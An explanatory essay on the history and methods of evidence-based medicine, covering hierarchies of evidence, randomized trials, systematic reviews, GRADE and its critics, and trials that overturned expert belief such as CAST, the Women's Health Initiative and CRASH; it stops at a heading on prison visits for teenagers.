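# Evidence-based medicine, evidence-based policy and their critics

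## What is evidence-based medicine and where did it come from?

Evidence-based medicine is an approach to medical care in which doctors base their decisions, as far as they can, on systematic research into what happens to patients, and trust some kinds of research more than others. A group of doctors and epidemiologists, many of them at McMaster University in Canada, introduced it under that name in the early 1990s. Its best-known feature is a ranking of studies that puts randomized trials at or near the top. Governments later applied similar rankings to schools, social programs and foreign aid, a practice usually called evidence-based policy. Critics in medicine and in policy have argued ever since about how far to rely on such rankings.

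### One operation and several kinds of evidence

*What kind of evidence is it that Evidence-Based Medicine advocates want* (2002) recounts the history of an operation on the arteries of the brain, which illustrates the basic terms. Some people who have had a minor stroke have a narrowed artery leading to the front of the brain. Surgeons found that they could get blood past the narrowing by joining an artery on the outside of the head to one just inside the skull. A stroke kills brain tissue by starving it of blood, and the bypass delivers more blood, so the bypass should prevent strokes. Evidence of this kind, about the parts and processes by which a cause would produce its effect, is called mechanistic evidence. The first steps in the reasoning were well supported. The operation was feasible in most patients, and blood flow beyond the narrowing did increase.

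By 1985 surgeons had also published about 200 case series, which describe patients before and after an operation and sometimes compare them with patients from earlier reports. In nearly all of them, the surgeons concluded that their patients had benefited. But people partly recover from a minor stroke whatever their doctor does, and a case series cannot show how the same patients would have fared without surgery.

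Comparing them with patients who had no operation would be better. This would be an observational study, which compares people who received different treatments that the researcher did not assign. Its major weakness is confounding, a difference between the groups, other than the treatment, that affects the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the operation has no effect. Of 100 fairly fit patients, 10 will have another stroke within five years, and of 100 frail patients, 30 will. Surgeons prefer patients who are likely to survive surgery, so they operate on 80 of the fit patients and 20 of the frail ones. The 100 patients who had the operation then have 8 + 6 = 14 strokes, and the 100 who did not have 2 + 24 = 26, so the operation appears to cut strokes almost by half. If the researcher has recorded frailty, they can compare fit patients with fit and frail with frail, and the apparent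 benefit disappears. This adjustment works only for differences that somebody thought of and measured.

In a randomized trial, researchers recruit patients who could all have the operation, choose who gets it at random instead of leaving the choice to the surgeon, then follow both groups and count the strokes. In the invented example, each group would have about 50 fit and 50 frail patients, and about 20 strokes. The balance is never exact, but it tends to improve as trials get larger, and it extends to differences that nobody has measured or suspects.

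A large randomized trial of the bypass, reported in 1985, found no reduction in strokes. Further analysis found that patients with higher rates of blood flow after the bypass were worse off, and that surgery had blunted the natural recovery from the first stroke. Surgeons soon stopped using the operation to prevent strokes. Doubts then arose about an older procedure, carotid endarterectomy, in which a surgeon clears a narrowed artery in the neck, because it rested on much the same reasoning. Several randomized trials found that it substantially benefited patients with symptoms and severe narrowing, but not those with mild narrowing or no symptoms. The physiological reasoning behind both operations was plausible, but surgeons could not use it to predict which one would work, or for whom.

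### Cochrane, McMaster and Eddy

Archie Cochrane, a Scottish physician and epidemiologist, began to doubt much of medicine while he was a prisoner of war in the 1940s. He treated fellow prisoners for tuberculosis, and later wrote that he had known of no real evidence that any treatment he could offer them worked. He feared that he had shortened some of their lives by intervening. In 1972 he published *Effectiveness and Efficiency*, a short book on Britain's National Health Service, in which he complained that the service was absorbing ever more resources for too little result, and that clinicians either failed to run randomized trials or ignored the findings they disliked. According to Worrall (2007), in *Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine*, the later movement learned from Cochrane that there is no reason to suppose modern medicine is free of treatments like bloodletting, which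 doctors sincerely swore by for centuries because of their own experience.

In 1979, Cochrane added a second complaint, that nobody had collected the existing trials. He wanted the profession to organize a "critical summary, by speciality or subspecialty, adapted periodically, of all relevant randomised controlled trials" (quoted in Djulbegovic and Guyatt, 2017, *Progress in evidence-based medicine*).

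In Canada, evidence-based medicine began with teaching. Zimerman's short history of the movement, *Evidence-Based Medicine* (2013), traces its methods to clinical epidemiology, which applies epidemiologists' statistical tools to questions about the care of individual patients. McMaster's medical school, founded in 1968, set up the first university department in the subject and put David Sackett in charge. The school taught through clinical problems in small groups, and Sackett fitted epidemiology to that format. His 1978 course, "Critical Appraisal", trained students to read a published study of a diagnostic test or treatment and judge for themselves whether its methods supported its conclusions. A series of articles in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal* followed in 1981, and a textbook in 1985.

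Newton (2001), in *Rationalism and Empiricism in Modern Medicine*, recalls the kind of practice such a course was meant to change. Around 1990, as a new attending physician in an American university hospital, he noticed that every heart patient on his ward received a calcium channel blocker, a type of drug that lowers the heart rate and eases the strain on the heart's wall. By then, more than thirty randomized trials supported a different type of drug, beta-blockers, for patients who had had a heart attack, and early evidence suggested that calcium channel blockers might make matters worse. Newton thought drug company money and medical fashion played a part. But he thought the most likely explanation was that his colleagues gave more weight to a persuasive mechanism than to the trials, because calcium channel blockers seemed to do what beta-blockers did without the side effects.

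David Eddy, an American physician and mathematician, worked on the same problem through guidelines, the published recommendations that tell doctors how to handle a condition. During the 1980s he worked on formal methods for writing them, and by 1990 he was using the phrase "evidence-based" for guidelines that set out the relevant evidence and tied each recommendation to it rather than to customary practice or expert belief. In *The Origins of Evidence-Based Medicine*, Eddy (2011) describes the movement as the merging of several lines of research that began separately. His own line and McMaster's differed over who should appraise the evidence. Sackett wanted every doctor to be able to appraise a study, while Eddy's approach needed only a small panel with the right skills, whose conclusions other doctors could use. Experience favored Eddy's approach. Djulbegovic and Guyatt acknowledge that,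 after a decade of teaching, few clinicians would ever have the skills for sophisticated appraisal, and those few would seldom have the time.

### The name and the 1992 article

Gordon Guyatt, a younger member of Sackett's department, named evidence-based medicine. He used the term for a new residency program at McMaster built around critical appraisal, and published it in a brief 1991 editorial. In a passage that Rysavy (2013) quotes in *Evidence-Based Medicine*, Guyatt wrote that doctors had formerly learned to look to authority, such as a textbook, an expert lecturer or a senior colleague, and that evidence-based medicine used "additional strategies".

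The Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group (1992) brought the idea to a wider audience that November in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. *Evidence-Based Medicine* announced a new paradigm for medical practice that would play down intuition, unsystematic clinical experience and reasoning from the physiology of disease "as sufficient grounds for clinical decision making", and stress the examination of evidence from clinical research. Doctors would need to learn to search the literature and apply formal rules to what they found.

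According to Zimerman, little of this was new in 1992 except the presentation, since the methods were nearly a quarter of a century old. Guyatt, who had belonged to a group of activist young doctors, wrote in language close to that of a manifesto. He planned the publication with Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of *JAMA*, and they published the first article under the name of a working group, without individual authors, which made it look like a consensus. The journal originally planned ten articles in the series but printed 32. In 1992 only two article titles contained the phrase "evidence-based medicine", but within five years more than a thousand articles had used it.

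### The Cochrane Collaboration and the systematic review

None of this answered Cochrane's second complaint, because a doctor who had mastered critical appraisal still had far too much to read. Sackett, Rosenberg, Gray and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence based medicine*, estimated that keeping up with general medicine meant reading 19 articles a day, every day of the year, when British hospital consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week. Iain Chalmers, a British health researcher who had spent years collecting trials on pregnancy and childbirth, wanted the research to be summarised once, properly, for everyone to use. In 1993 he and others founded the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network of researchers who prepare systematic reviews and keep them up to date. Djulbegovic and Guyatt counted more than 37,000 collaborators in over 130 countries by 2017.

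A systematic review is a search for and appraisal of all the studies on a question, by rules stated in advance. An ordinary review article leaves its author free to cite the studies that come to mind, or those that suit the argument. The procedure for a systematic review closes off that freedom step by step:

1. The reviewers fix the question: which patients, which treatment, compared with what, and judged by which outcomes. For the neck operation this might be patients with recent symptoms, surgery plus drugs against drugs alone, and strokes or deaths within a set number of years.
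2. They write a protocol that says which studies will count and how they will analyze them, and they register it publicly before they know the answer.
3. They search several databases, trial registers and reference lists, and look for unpublished trials too, because trials with disappointing results are less likely to reach a journal.
4. Two people, working separately, check each study against the protocol and settle their disagreements by a rule.
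5. They extract the results of each study and judge how its conduct could have biased them, for instance through patients who dropped out, or through doctors who could guess the next assignment.
6. If the studies are similar enough, they combine the results. If not, they describe them side by side.
7. They rate how far the whole body of evidence deserves trust, now often with a system called GRADE, and they repeat the search as new studies appear.

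Meta-analysis, the method used to combine studies in the sixth step, statistically pools their results into a single estimate. In its simplest form, this estimate is a weighted average in which each trial's weight is one divided by the square of its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the result), so more precise trials count for more. In an invented example, a treatment lowered the risk of stroke by 2, 5, 6 and 7 percentage points in four trials, each with a standard error of 4 points. The usual 95 percent margin for each trial is about 8 points in either direction, so none of them alone rules out the possibility that the treatment does nothing. Pooled, they give a reduction of 5 points with a standard error of 2, and a range of roughly 1 to 9. This is fairly good evidence of a benefit, provided that the trials measured the same effect and no other trial's results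 have been withheld. Pooling reduces the error due to chance but not any bias that the trials share.

Systematic reviews can cover studies other than trials. Djulbegovic and Guyatt credit them with helping to overturn decades of advice against laying babies on their backs to sleep. That advice put infants at risk of sudden death, and the studies behind its reversal were observational. Chalmers argued more generally that people had suffered and died because nobody had added up evidence that researchers already had.

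### How strong was the claim?

The movement's most quoted definition comes from the 1996 editorial by Sackett and colleagues, who called evidence-based medicine the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about individual patients. They said that good doctors use both research and their own clinical expertise, that neither is enough alone, and that doctors need expertise to decide whether a research finding applies to a particular patient. They denied that the approach was restricted to randomized trials. Questions about diagnosis or prognosis require other kinds of study. Some questions about treatment don't require a trial, as when a therapy succeeds against an otherwise fatal condition, and sometimes doctors can't wait for one. Where no trial existed, they said, doctors should use the next best evidence.

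Sackett's textbook, also called *Evidence-Based Medicine*, gave a blunter instruction. If a study was not randomized, the first edition advised, "stop reading it and go on to the next article in your search" (quoted in Blunt 2015, *Hierarchies of Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine*). The 1996 editorial lists the textbook as in press, and much the same people wrote both at about the same time, so the instruction was not early zeal that the definition later corrected. One can read it charitably as a tip for a busy doctor sorting through search results on a treatment, where the next study may be better. But a student could just as easily conclude that unrandomized studies are worthless.

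The 1992 article had the same ambiguity. Its claim that physiology and experience are not *sufficient* grounds for a decision is modest, and the bypass operation supports it. But the qualification was easy to miss. Worrall's quotation of the sentence has an ellipsis in place of the words about sufficient grounds, and what remains seems to demote physiology in general. He grants that the movement's leaders may have some justification for denying that they ever held the strong view, but replies that they can hardly feel aggrieved if the message that reached the profession was "no randomized trial, no evidence".

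The name "evidence-based medicine" has covered at least three claims. The weakest is that doctors should use the best available research. Almost nobody disputes this, and Blunt finds the 1996 definition uninformative for that reason, since it leaves open what the best evidence is. The strongest is that only randomized trials count as evidence. Worrall has heard people defend this in discussion, but the movement's influential figures disowned it in print. The claim that has shaped practice falls between these two. It is that, on questions of treatment, a randomized trial is so much less likely to mislead than experience, physiology or observational studies that doctors should generally prefer its result.

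Ten years after the launch, *What kind of evidence is it that Evidence-Based Medicine advocates want* already conceded a good deal to the critics. It described the idea that the approach might replace traditional medicine as an initial misconception, and accepted that observational studies agree with randomized trials more often than not. It also conceded that there was no convincing direct evidence for the movement's basic assumption, that patients do better when their doctors practice this way, which nobody had tested in a trial.

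## How does a hierarchy of evidence rank studies, and why are randomized trials at the top?

A hierarchy of evidence ranks kinds of study by how far a reader can trust their results. The ranking is based on how researchers carry out each kind of study, since a reader who knows this can judge how easily a study could mislead, even before seeing what it found. Blunt, whose thesis includes a history of these hierarchies, dates the first true one to 1979, more than a decade before evidence-based medicine had a name. An earlier table, in Campbell and Stanley's 1963 book on research design, listed the weaknesses of different designs without ranking them.

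### From four levels to ten

The Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination drew up the 1979 ranking for *The periodic health examination* (1979), a report on what doctors should do at routine checkups. Its members, who included David Sackett, reviewed the evidence on preventing 78 conditions. They sorted the evidence for each preventive measure into four levels:

- Level I: at least one properly randomized trial.
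- Level II-1: well-designed cohort or case-control studies, preferably from more than one center.
- Level II-2: comparisons between times or places with and without the measure, or dramatic results without a comparison group.
- Level III: expert opinion and clinical experience.

Cohort and case-control studies are both observational. In a cohort study, researchers follow people who had a treatment and people who did not, and count the outcomes in each group. In a case-control study, they start from the outcome. They might take people who have had a stroke and similar people who have not, and look back to see who had the treatment. The task force later gave penicillin in the 1940s as an example of a dramatic result, in *Periodic health examination, 1999 update* (1999).

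The strength of a recommendation followed directly from the level of the evidence. Atkins, Eccles and colleagues (2004), in *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations*, thought the system's simplicity was both its strength and its main weakness. It was easy to understand, but users had to decide for themselves whether a small, badly designed trial belonged in level I, what to do when trials disagreed, and whether an observational study should stay in level II however convincing it was.

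Later authors added more levels. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, or CEBM, published a ranking that Sackett and others had worked on since 1998 and that Jeremy Howick updated in 2009. For questions about treatment, it has ten levels:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1a | Systematic review of randomized trials whose results broadly agree |
| 1b | One randomized trial with a narrow margin of error |
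| 1c | "All or none": all patients used to die and some now survive, or some used to die and none now do |
| 2a | Systematic review of cohort studies |
| 2b | One cohort study, or a poor randomized trial |
| 2c | Research on outcomes in routine care, or comparisons of whole populations |
| 3a | Systematic review of case-control studies |
| 3b | One case-control study |
| 4 | Case series, and poor cohort or case-control studies |
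| 5 | Expert opinion without explicit appraisal of studies, or reasoning from physiology, laboratory research or "first principles" |

Further down the table, researchers have fewer ways to rule out other explanations for their results. A cohort study has a comparison group, but patients or their doctors choose the treatment. A case-control study has the same problem and also depends on old records or memories. A case series has no comparison group, and experts may give an opinion without having counted any outcomes.

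According to Blunt, no hierarchy included laboratory research or reasoning from mechanisms until 1998. Before that, a doctor could treat them as a different source of knowledge, to use alongside trials and cohort studies. Placing them at the bottom changed them "from something separate to something subordinate". Blunt argues from this that the movement's claims became stronger in the years around 2000, contrary to the familiar story that it began with extreme claims and later moderated them.

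CEBM ranks randomized trials first only when the question is what a treatment does. If a doctor wants to know how a disease is likely to develop, the best source is a review of cohort studies that follow patients from an early stage.

### What chance assignment does

Every patient has two possible outcomes: Y₁, what will happen with the treatment, and Y₀, what will happen without it. The effect of the treatment on that patient is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe both, so researchers compare the average Y₁ of people who had the treatment with the average Y₀ of people who did not. Subtracting and adding back the average Y₀ of the treated patients splits this comparison in two:

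observed difference = average (Y₁ − Y₀) among the treated + (average Y₀ among the treated − average Y₀ among the untreated)

The part before the plus sign is the causal effect. The part in the final parentheses is selection bias, the difference there would have been between the groups if nobody had been treated. In the invented bypass example, the operation did nothing, so the entire observed difference of 14 − 26 = −12 strokes per hundred patients was selection bias.

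Now take four patients who would spend 6, 8, 12 and 14 days in hospital without a certain drug. The drug shortens every stay by 2 days. If a doctor gives it to the two who are least ill, they stay an average of 5 days and the others an average of 13. The drug seems to save 8 days, but 6 of those are selection bias. Suppose instead that the doctor draws two of the four names from a hat. There are six equally likely draws:

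| Who gets the drug (days without it) | Average stay with drug | Average stay of the others | Observed difference | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 8 | 5 | 13 | −8 | −6 |
| 6 and 12 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −2 |
| 6 and 14 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 8 and 12 | 8 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 8 and 14 | 9 | 9 | 0 | +2 |
| 12 and 14 | 11 | 7 | +4 | +6 |

The selection biases add up to zero, and the observed differences average −2, which is the true effect. The same holds for any set of patients if everyone has the same chance of getting the treatment. The expected average of Y₀ in each group is then the average for everyone in the trial, so the expected difference in Y₀ between the groups is zero. The researchers do not need to know why one patient would stay 6 days and another 14.

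"Expected" here means averaged over all possible draws, but a single draw can be badly wrong. In the last row, a useful drug appears to keep people in hospital for 4 extra days. With four patients, the standard error is about 3.7 days, so the trial would be useless. With 400 patients in the same proportions, the standard error falls to about a third of a day.

### Problems that a random draw leaves unsolved

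Larger trials reduce chance imbalance, but they do not solve other problems, such as patients dropping out. Randomization makes the groups comparable at the start, but dropouts can make them differ later. Suppose a drug is useless and 40 out of 100 patients recover in each group, but 20 of the patients who do not recover on the drug stop taking it because of side effects. If researchers count only those who finished, they will find that 40 out of 80 patients recovered on the drug, or 50 percent, against 40 percent without it. The usual protection is intention-to-treat analysis, in which researchers count all patients in their original groups, whether or not they finished the treatment. This works only if the researchers can find out what happened to the patients who left. CEBM places a trial that lost track of more than a fifth of its patients at level 2b, alongside cohort studies.

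The groups can also come to differ for reasons other than the treatment itself if people know who is getting it. A doctor who hopes for a good result may look after the treated patients more carefully, or judge their progress more generously. Patients who know they are taking a placebo, a dummy treatment, may expect less and report less improvement. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the treatment, but this is hard to arrange for treatments like surgery.

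Publication bias, the shortage of disappointing results in journals, affects the whole set of trials rather than any one of them. Worrall notes that it arises partly because researchers have often not bothered to submit such results. If journals printed only the trials in the first two rows of the table above, the published average would be −6 days, three times the real effect, even though each trial was properly randomized. Many countries now require researchers to register trials in advance, which helps with new trials but cannot recover missing results from old ones.

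### Can a trial balance every confounder?

Worrall mainly criticizes the argument that randomization controls for all confounders, known and unknown, which he thinks has convinced most doctors. Taken literally, this claim is false. Guides to running trials recommend checking the groups for imbalances after random assignment, which would be pointless if randomization guaranteed balance.

Worrall also rejects the more careful claim that randomization makes balance probable. In orthodox statistics, he argues, a probability describes what would happen over an endless series of draws, but researchers draw only once, and any factor may be badly unbalanced in that draw. The list of factors that could matter is also endless, so even if each one is unlikely to be unbalanced, it does not follow that all of them are likely to be balanced.

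Worrall illustrates this with a trial that Leibovici published in 2001. The 3,393 patients had been in an Israeli hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. In 2000, Leibovici randomly divided them into two groups, and someone said a short prayer for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer, and both differences were statistically significant. Neither Leibovici nor Worrall believed that the prayer had worked. Worrall concludes that some unknown factors must have been unbalanced between the groups, even though the trial was large and impeccably randomized.

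The statistical reply is that a trial needs groups with a similar average Y₀, even if they don't match on every factor. Each patient's Y₀ combines the effects of all the factors, including unknown ones, so an excess of frail patients in one group may offset an excess of smokers in the other. Researchers cannot see how much imbalance remains in their own trial, but they can estimate its likely size from how much patients vary within each group. The standard error is that estimate. The margin of error around a trial's result therefore allows for chance imbalance in unknown factors, whereas the margin of error in an observational study does not allow for imbalance caused by the choices of doctors and patients.

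The prayer trial is consistent with this reply. Its p-values were 0.01 for hospital stay and 0.04 for fever. If prayer does nothing, chance alone will produce differences at least that large in about 1 in 100 trials for hospital stay and 4 in 100 for fever. A reader who thinks that prayer cannot change the past should conclude that this was one of those trials. Leibovici also said that no result could make such an improbable claim believable. The case shows that readers should consider how plausible a treatment was beforehand when they interpret a trial's result, but it doesn't show that the margin of error was wrong.

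Worrall accepts one argument for randomization, which he calls "cast-iron": randomization prevents doctors from steering the patients they favor into one group, the only problem he calls "selection bias". But he thinks other methods would work as well, such as ordering patients by birthday and alternating between treatments labeled A and B. He thinks a researcher can do no better once the groups match on every factor that background knowledge makes plausible. His real disagreement with the statisticians is over this last claim, because a researcher who draws lots can calculate how far unmeasured factors might have shifted the result, while one who matches patients on age and severity cannot.

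The statistical reply does not justify ranking every trial above every observational study, because the trial of four patients is unbiased but too small to be useful. Worrall quotes a more cautious rule, that high-quality trials "trump any number of observational studies", but someone still has to decide which trials are high-quality and whether they answer the question at hand.

### How GRADE works

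GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a step-by-step system for making those decisions. An informal group of researchers, including Gordon Guyatt, first published it in 2004, after Atkins and colleagues reviewed six existing systems and found important shortcomings in all of them. In *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future* (2018), Alhazzani and Guyatt counted more than 100 organizations that had endorsed or adopted it, including the World Health Organization and Cochrane.

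Reviewers begin with a systematic review and rate the overall quality of the evidence on each outcome that matters to patients as high, moderate, low or very low. Having a systematic review does not in itself raise the rating because, as Atkins and colleagues observed, a well-conducted review may contain only poor studies.

1. Reviewers set the starting level. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low.
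2. They look for five reasons to lower the rating, usually by one level and sometimes by two. These are risk of bias (for example, patients knew which treatment they had, or many dropped out), inconsistency (the studies disagree and nobody can explain why), imprecision (the margin of error is wide), indirectness (the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question) and publication bias.
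3. They look for three reasons to raise it, mainly for observational studies. The effect may be very large. It may grow with the dose. Or the likely confounding may work against the finding, as when sicker patients received the treatment and still did better.
4. A panel then decides what to recommend, taking into account benefits, harms, costs and what patients value, as well as the rating.

The arthritis drug benoxaprofen (Opren) predates GRADE, but it shows how a GRADE rating could work. According to Worrall, the drug did very well in randomized trials, so the evidence that it relieves pain would start at high. However, the trials admitted only people aged 18 to 65, and most people with this kind of pain are older. A panel advising on elderly patients would lower the rating to moderate for indirectness, or to low if it thought the age difference very serious. It would rate the evidence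 on fatal side effects separately, and probably lower that rating further for imprecision, since trials rarely include enough patients to measure rare harms. When older patients began to take the drug, a number of them died of liver and kidney failure, and it was withdrawn.

A rating can also go up. Nobody has run a randomized trial of insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, so the evidence starts at low. Alhazzani and Guyatt rate it high because patients respond so strongly, quickly and consistently. The 200 case series on the bypass operation would not have qualified for this increase, because natural recovery made the operation look better than it was.

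Recommendations are either strong or weak. A strong one means that all or nearly all well-informed patients would choose the treatment, and a weak one means that most would but a sizable minority would not. A panel can be sure of a treatment's effects and still recommend it only weakly because the benefits barely outweigh the harms. When CEBM revised its own ranking, Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *The 2011 Oxford CEBM Evidence Levels of Evidence (Introductory Document)*, decided against definitive recommendations and instead offered a simpler list that doctors can use even when no systematic review exists.

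### Is GRADE more than organized opinion?

Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018), in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, argue that GRADE's rules lack justification. Nobody has defined the line between a "serious" and a "very serious" limitation, or said what rating a treatment needs before a panel should recommend it. The size of the deductions also seems arbitrary. A trial loses one level if patients knew which treatment they were getting, and it can lose the same amount if company sponsorship makes selective reporting likely. Mercuri and colleagues see no reason why these problems should reduce confidence equally.

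They also object to how GRADE links confidence to study design. A doctor who understands how a drug works, and has used similar drugs for years, might reasonably feel confident after one good observational study. The same doctor might doubt a single good randomized trial of a treatment with no known mechanism. Yet GRADE starts the observational study at low confidence and the trial at high confidence. The prayer trial is an extreme example, since none of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating concerns how plausible the treatment was.

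Some of their criticism is aimed at an early definition, in which a high rating meant that further research was unlikely to change confidence in the result. *Korean Medicine Clinical Practice Guidelines for Lumbar Herniated Intervertebral Disc in Adults* notes that the levels now describe current confidence, because further research isn't always possible. The new definition does not answer the objections about deductions and starting levels.

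Atkins and colleagues, who designed GRADE, wrote that any system needs judgment, and that GRADE aims to make judgments transparent and to guard against bias by being systematic and explicit. Mercuri and colleagues reply that it is unclear how a method that relies so much on judgment reduces bias. They have a point, since a biased panel can fill in every step of the form. But with GRADE, a reader can see that the panel lowered a rating for indirectness and argue with that decision. Under the 1979 system, the panel might have made the same decision without recording it.

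If the steps discipline judgment, different people should reach similar ratings. Atkins and colleagues reported low reproducibility for the six systems they reviewed before GRADE, but this was based on the opinions of twelve assessors, most of whom had helped develop one of the systems. When asked whether ratings were likely to be reproducible, most answered that they were not sure. Alhazzani and Guyatt, citing a 2013 study, say that agreement between GRADE raters is high when they are properly trained. Such agreement is useful, but it only shows that trained people apply the rules in the same way, not that findings rated high hold up better than findings rated low.

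### Average effects and individual patients

Blunt's main objection, which would apply even if every rating were correct, is that hierarchies, including GRADE, focus attention on average effects and away from how much the effects vary and why. Suppose two drugs each shorten hospital stays by 2 days on average. The first shortens every stay by 2 days, while the second shortens half of the stays by 6 days and lengthens the rest by 2. Large, well-run trials would find the same average effect for both, and reviewers could rate the evidence for both as high. A panel might then strongly recommend both, although half of the patients would be better off without the second drug. Blunt argues that good evidence about an average is not enough to justify a strong recommendation.

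Part of the difficulty is that a trial cannot directly show which patients benefited, because nobody sees both Y₁ and Y₀ for the same patient. Researchers can compare subgroups, as they did in the trials of carotid endarterectomy. But subgroups are smaller, so their results have wider margins of error, and researchers have to suspect in advance which differences between patients will matter. GRADE's inconsistency step deals with disagreement between studies and can miss variation among patients within a single trial.

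Atkins and colleagues partly anticipated the problem. They said panels should consider patients' baseline risk, which is how likely the bad outcome is without treatment, when deciding who a recommendation applies to. If a drug prevents a quarter of strokes, it will prevent an average of 5 strokes among 100 patients with a 20 percent risk but only 0.5 among 100 patients with a 2 percent risk, with the same side effects. This accounts for differences in risk but not in how patients respond to the drug. Blunt, who shares the movement's aims, wants it to give up hierarchies and look for other ways to appraise the evidence as a whole.

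## How often have randomized trials overturned what experts believed?

The bypass trial overturned a belief that many surgeons held for good reasons. In four other well-known cases, experts expected a treatment or program to help, but trials found it did harm. Famous cases cannot show how common such mistakes are, because people retell the worst ones. But researchers have also surveyed thousands of randomized trials and checked how often other kinds of study reach the same answers as those trials.

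### Drugs to steady the heartbeat

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and that several drugs suppressed the beats. They inferred that the drugs would prevent deaths, and prescribed them widely. Researchers tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* calls the trial "both disappointing and hugely influential".

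The investigators recruited patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. They first gave each patient a drug and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or a placebo, so the comparison included only people for whom the treatment already seemed to be working.

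The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989, when patients had been in the trial for an average of 10 months. The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. In the full results, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

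According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the CAST results led to a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, against giving flecainide to patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* recounts how guidelines then extended the ban to other drugs of the same class and to patients with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial had not enrolled. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that doctors turned to a different class of drugs, which had serious side effects of their own. All three articles favor reassessing flecainide, but their criticism of the guidelines does not challenge the trial's result for the patients it enrolled.

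### Hormones after menopause

The evidence for hormone therapy was better than the evidence for the heart drugs. In the Nurses' Health Study, a cohort study of more than 100,000 American nurses, women taking hormones after menopause had about 40 percent less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. Estrogen also improved cholesterol levels, which was a plausible explanation. By the 1990s hormones were the most commonly prescribed medications, according to *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019). Many doctors recommended them to prevent heart disease as well as to relieve hot flashes.

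In the Women's Health Initiative, researchers randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a placebo or to a combination of estrogen and progestin, a hormone that protects the lining of the womb. They stopped this trial in 2002, after following the women for an average of 5.2 years, because the harms of the hormones outweighed the benefits.

| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) |
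|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 164 | 122 |
| Stroke | 127 | 85 |
| Blood clot in the lung | 70 | 31 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 166 | 124 |
| Colorectal cancer | 45 | 67 |
| Hip fracture | 44 | 62 |
| Death from any cause | 231 | 218 |

The added risk to any one woman was small. If 10,000 women took the combination for a year, about 7 more would develop coronary heart disease than if they had taken a placebo. But the combination had not given the expected protection, and prescriptions fell sharply. Heart disease did not increase in a parallel trial that gave estrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy.

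Confounding was the obvious explanation for the conflict, since women who took hormones tended to be richer and healthier than those who did not. Later analyses found two others, one of which was when women started hormones. Women in the trial were 63 on average, and many were long past menopause, whereas most of the nurses had started hormones around the start of menopause. In 2007 the trial's investigators pooled their two trials and divided the women by time since menopause. Among women less than 10 years past menopause, the rate of heart disease on hormones was 0.76 times the rate on placebo (margin of error 0.50 to 1.16). Among those 20 or more years past it, the rate was 1.28 times that on placebo (1.03 to 1.58).

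The second explanation is the time since a woman started treatment. In the trial, heart risk was highest in the first year or so. The nurses filled in a questionnaire only every two years, so a nurse who started hormones and had a heart attack three months later might never have been counted as a user. Most of the users whom researchers counted had already come through the early period safely. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and other epidemiologists reanalyzed the nurses' records as if they came from a trial, comparing women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not. In the first two years, heart disease was 1.42 times as common among the starters, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 2.20. Over the whole period, it was about equally common in both groups. Hernán's group concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the disagreement between the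 nurses' study and the trial.

The nurses' data could therefore have given something close to the trial's answer. However, nobody published this analysis until six years after the trial, whose results gave researchers a reason to do it. It remains uncertain whether hormones protect the hearts of women who start early, because the margin of error for this group includes the possibility of no effect.

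In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it was removing the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone products. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb for estrogen taken alone. The FDA cited the age of the women in the trial and advised starting hormones within 10 years of menopause. This changes the advice for women with symptoms, but the FDA still has not approved hormones for preventing heart disease, the use that the trial tested.

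### Steroids after a head injury

For more than 30 years, some doctors gave corticosteroids to patients with serious head injuries because the drugs reduce inflammation and the pressure from a swelling brain can kill. In 1997 a systematic review of the existing randomized trials suggested that steroids lowered the death rate by one or two percentage points, but the trials were small and the margin of error included a possible increase.

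The CRASH trial was meant to settle whether steroids help after a head injury, using 20,000 patients. Hospitals in 49 countries randomly assigned adults who arrived within eight hours of their injury to a two-day infusion of the steroid methylprednisolone or a placebo. The investigators stopped the trial after 10,008 patients. Within two weeks, 1,052 of the 4,985 patients on the steroid had died (21.1 percent), against 893 of the 4,979 on placebo (17.9 percent). That is about one extra death for every 31 patients treated, and the investigators could not explain the increase.

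No doctor could have noticed such a difference from treating patients. In a hospital that treated 50 such patients a year, the steroid would have raised the expected number of deaths from about 9 to between 10 and 11, well within the ordinary variation from year to year. CRASH is also difficult to square with ranking evidence by design alone. The mistaken hope rested partly on a review of randomized trials, the top level of CEBM's table, and a much larger trial corrected it.

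### Prison visits for teenagers

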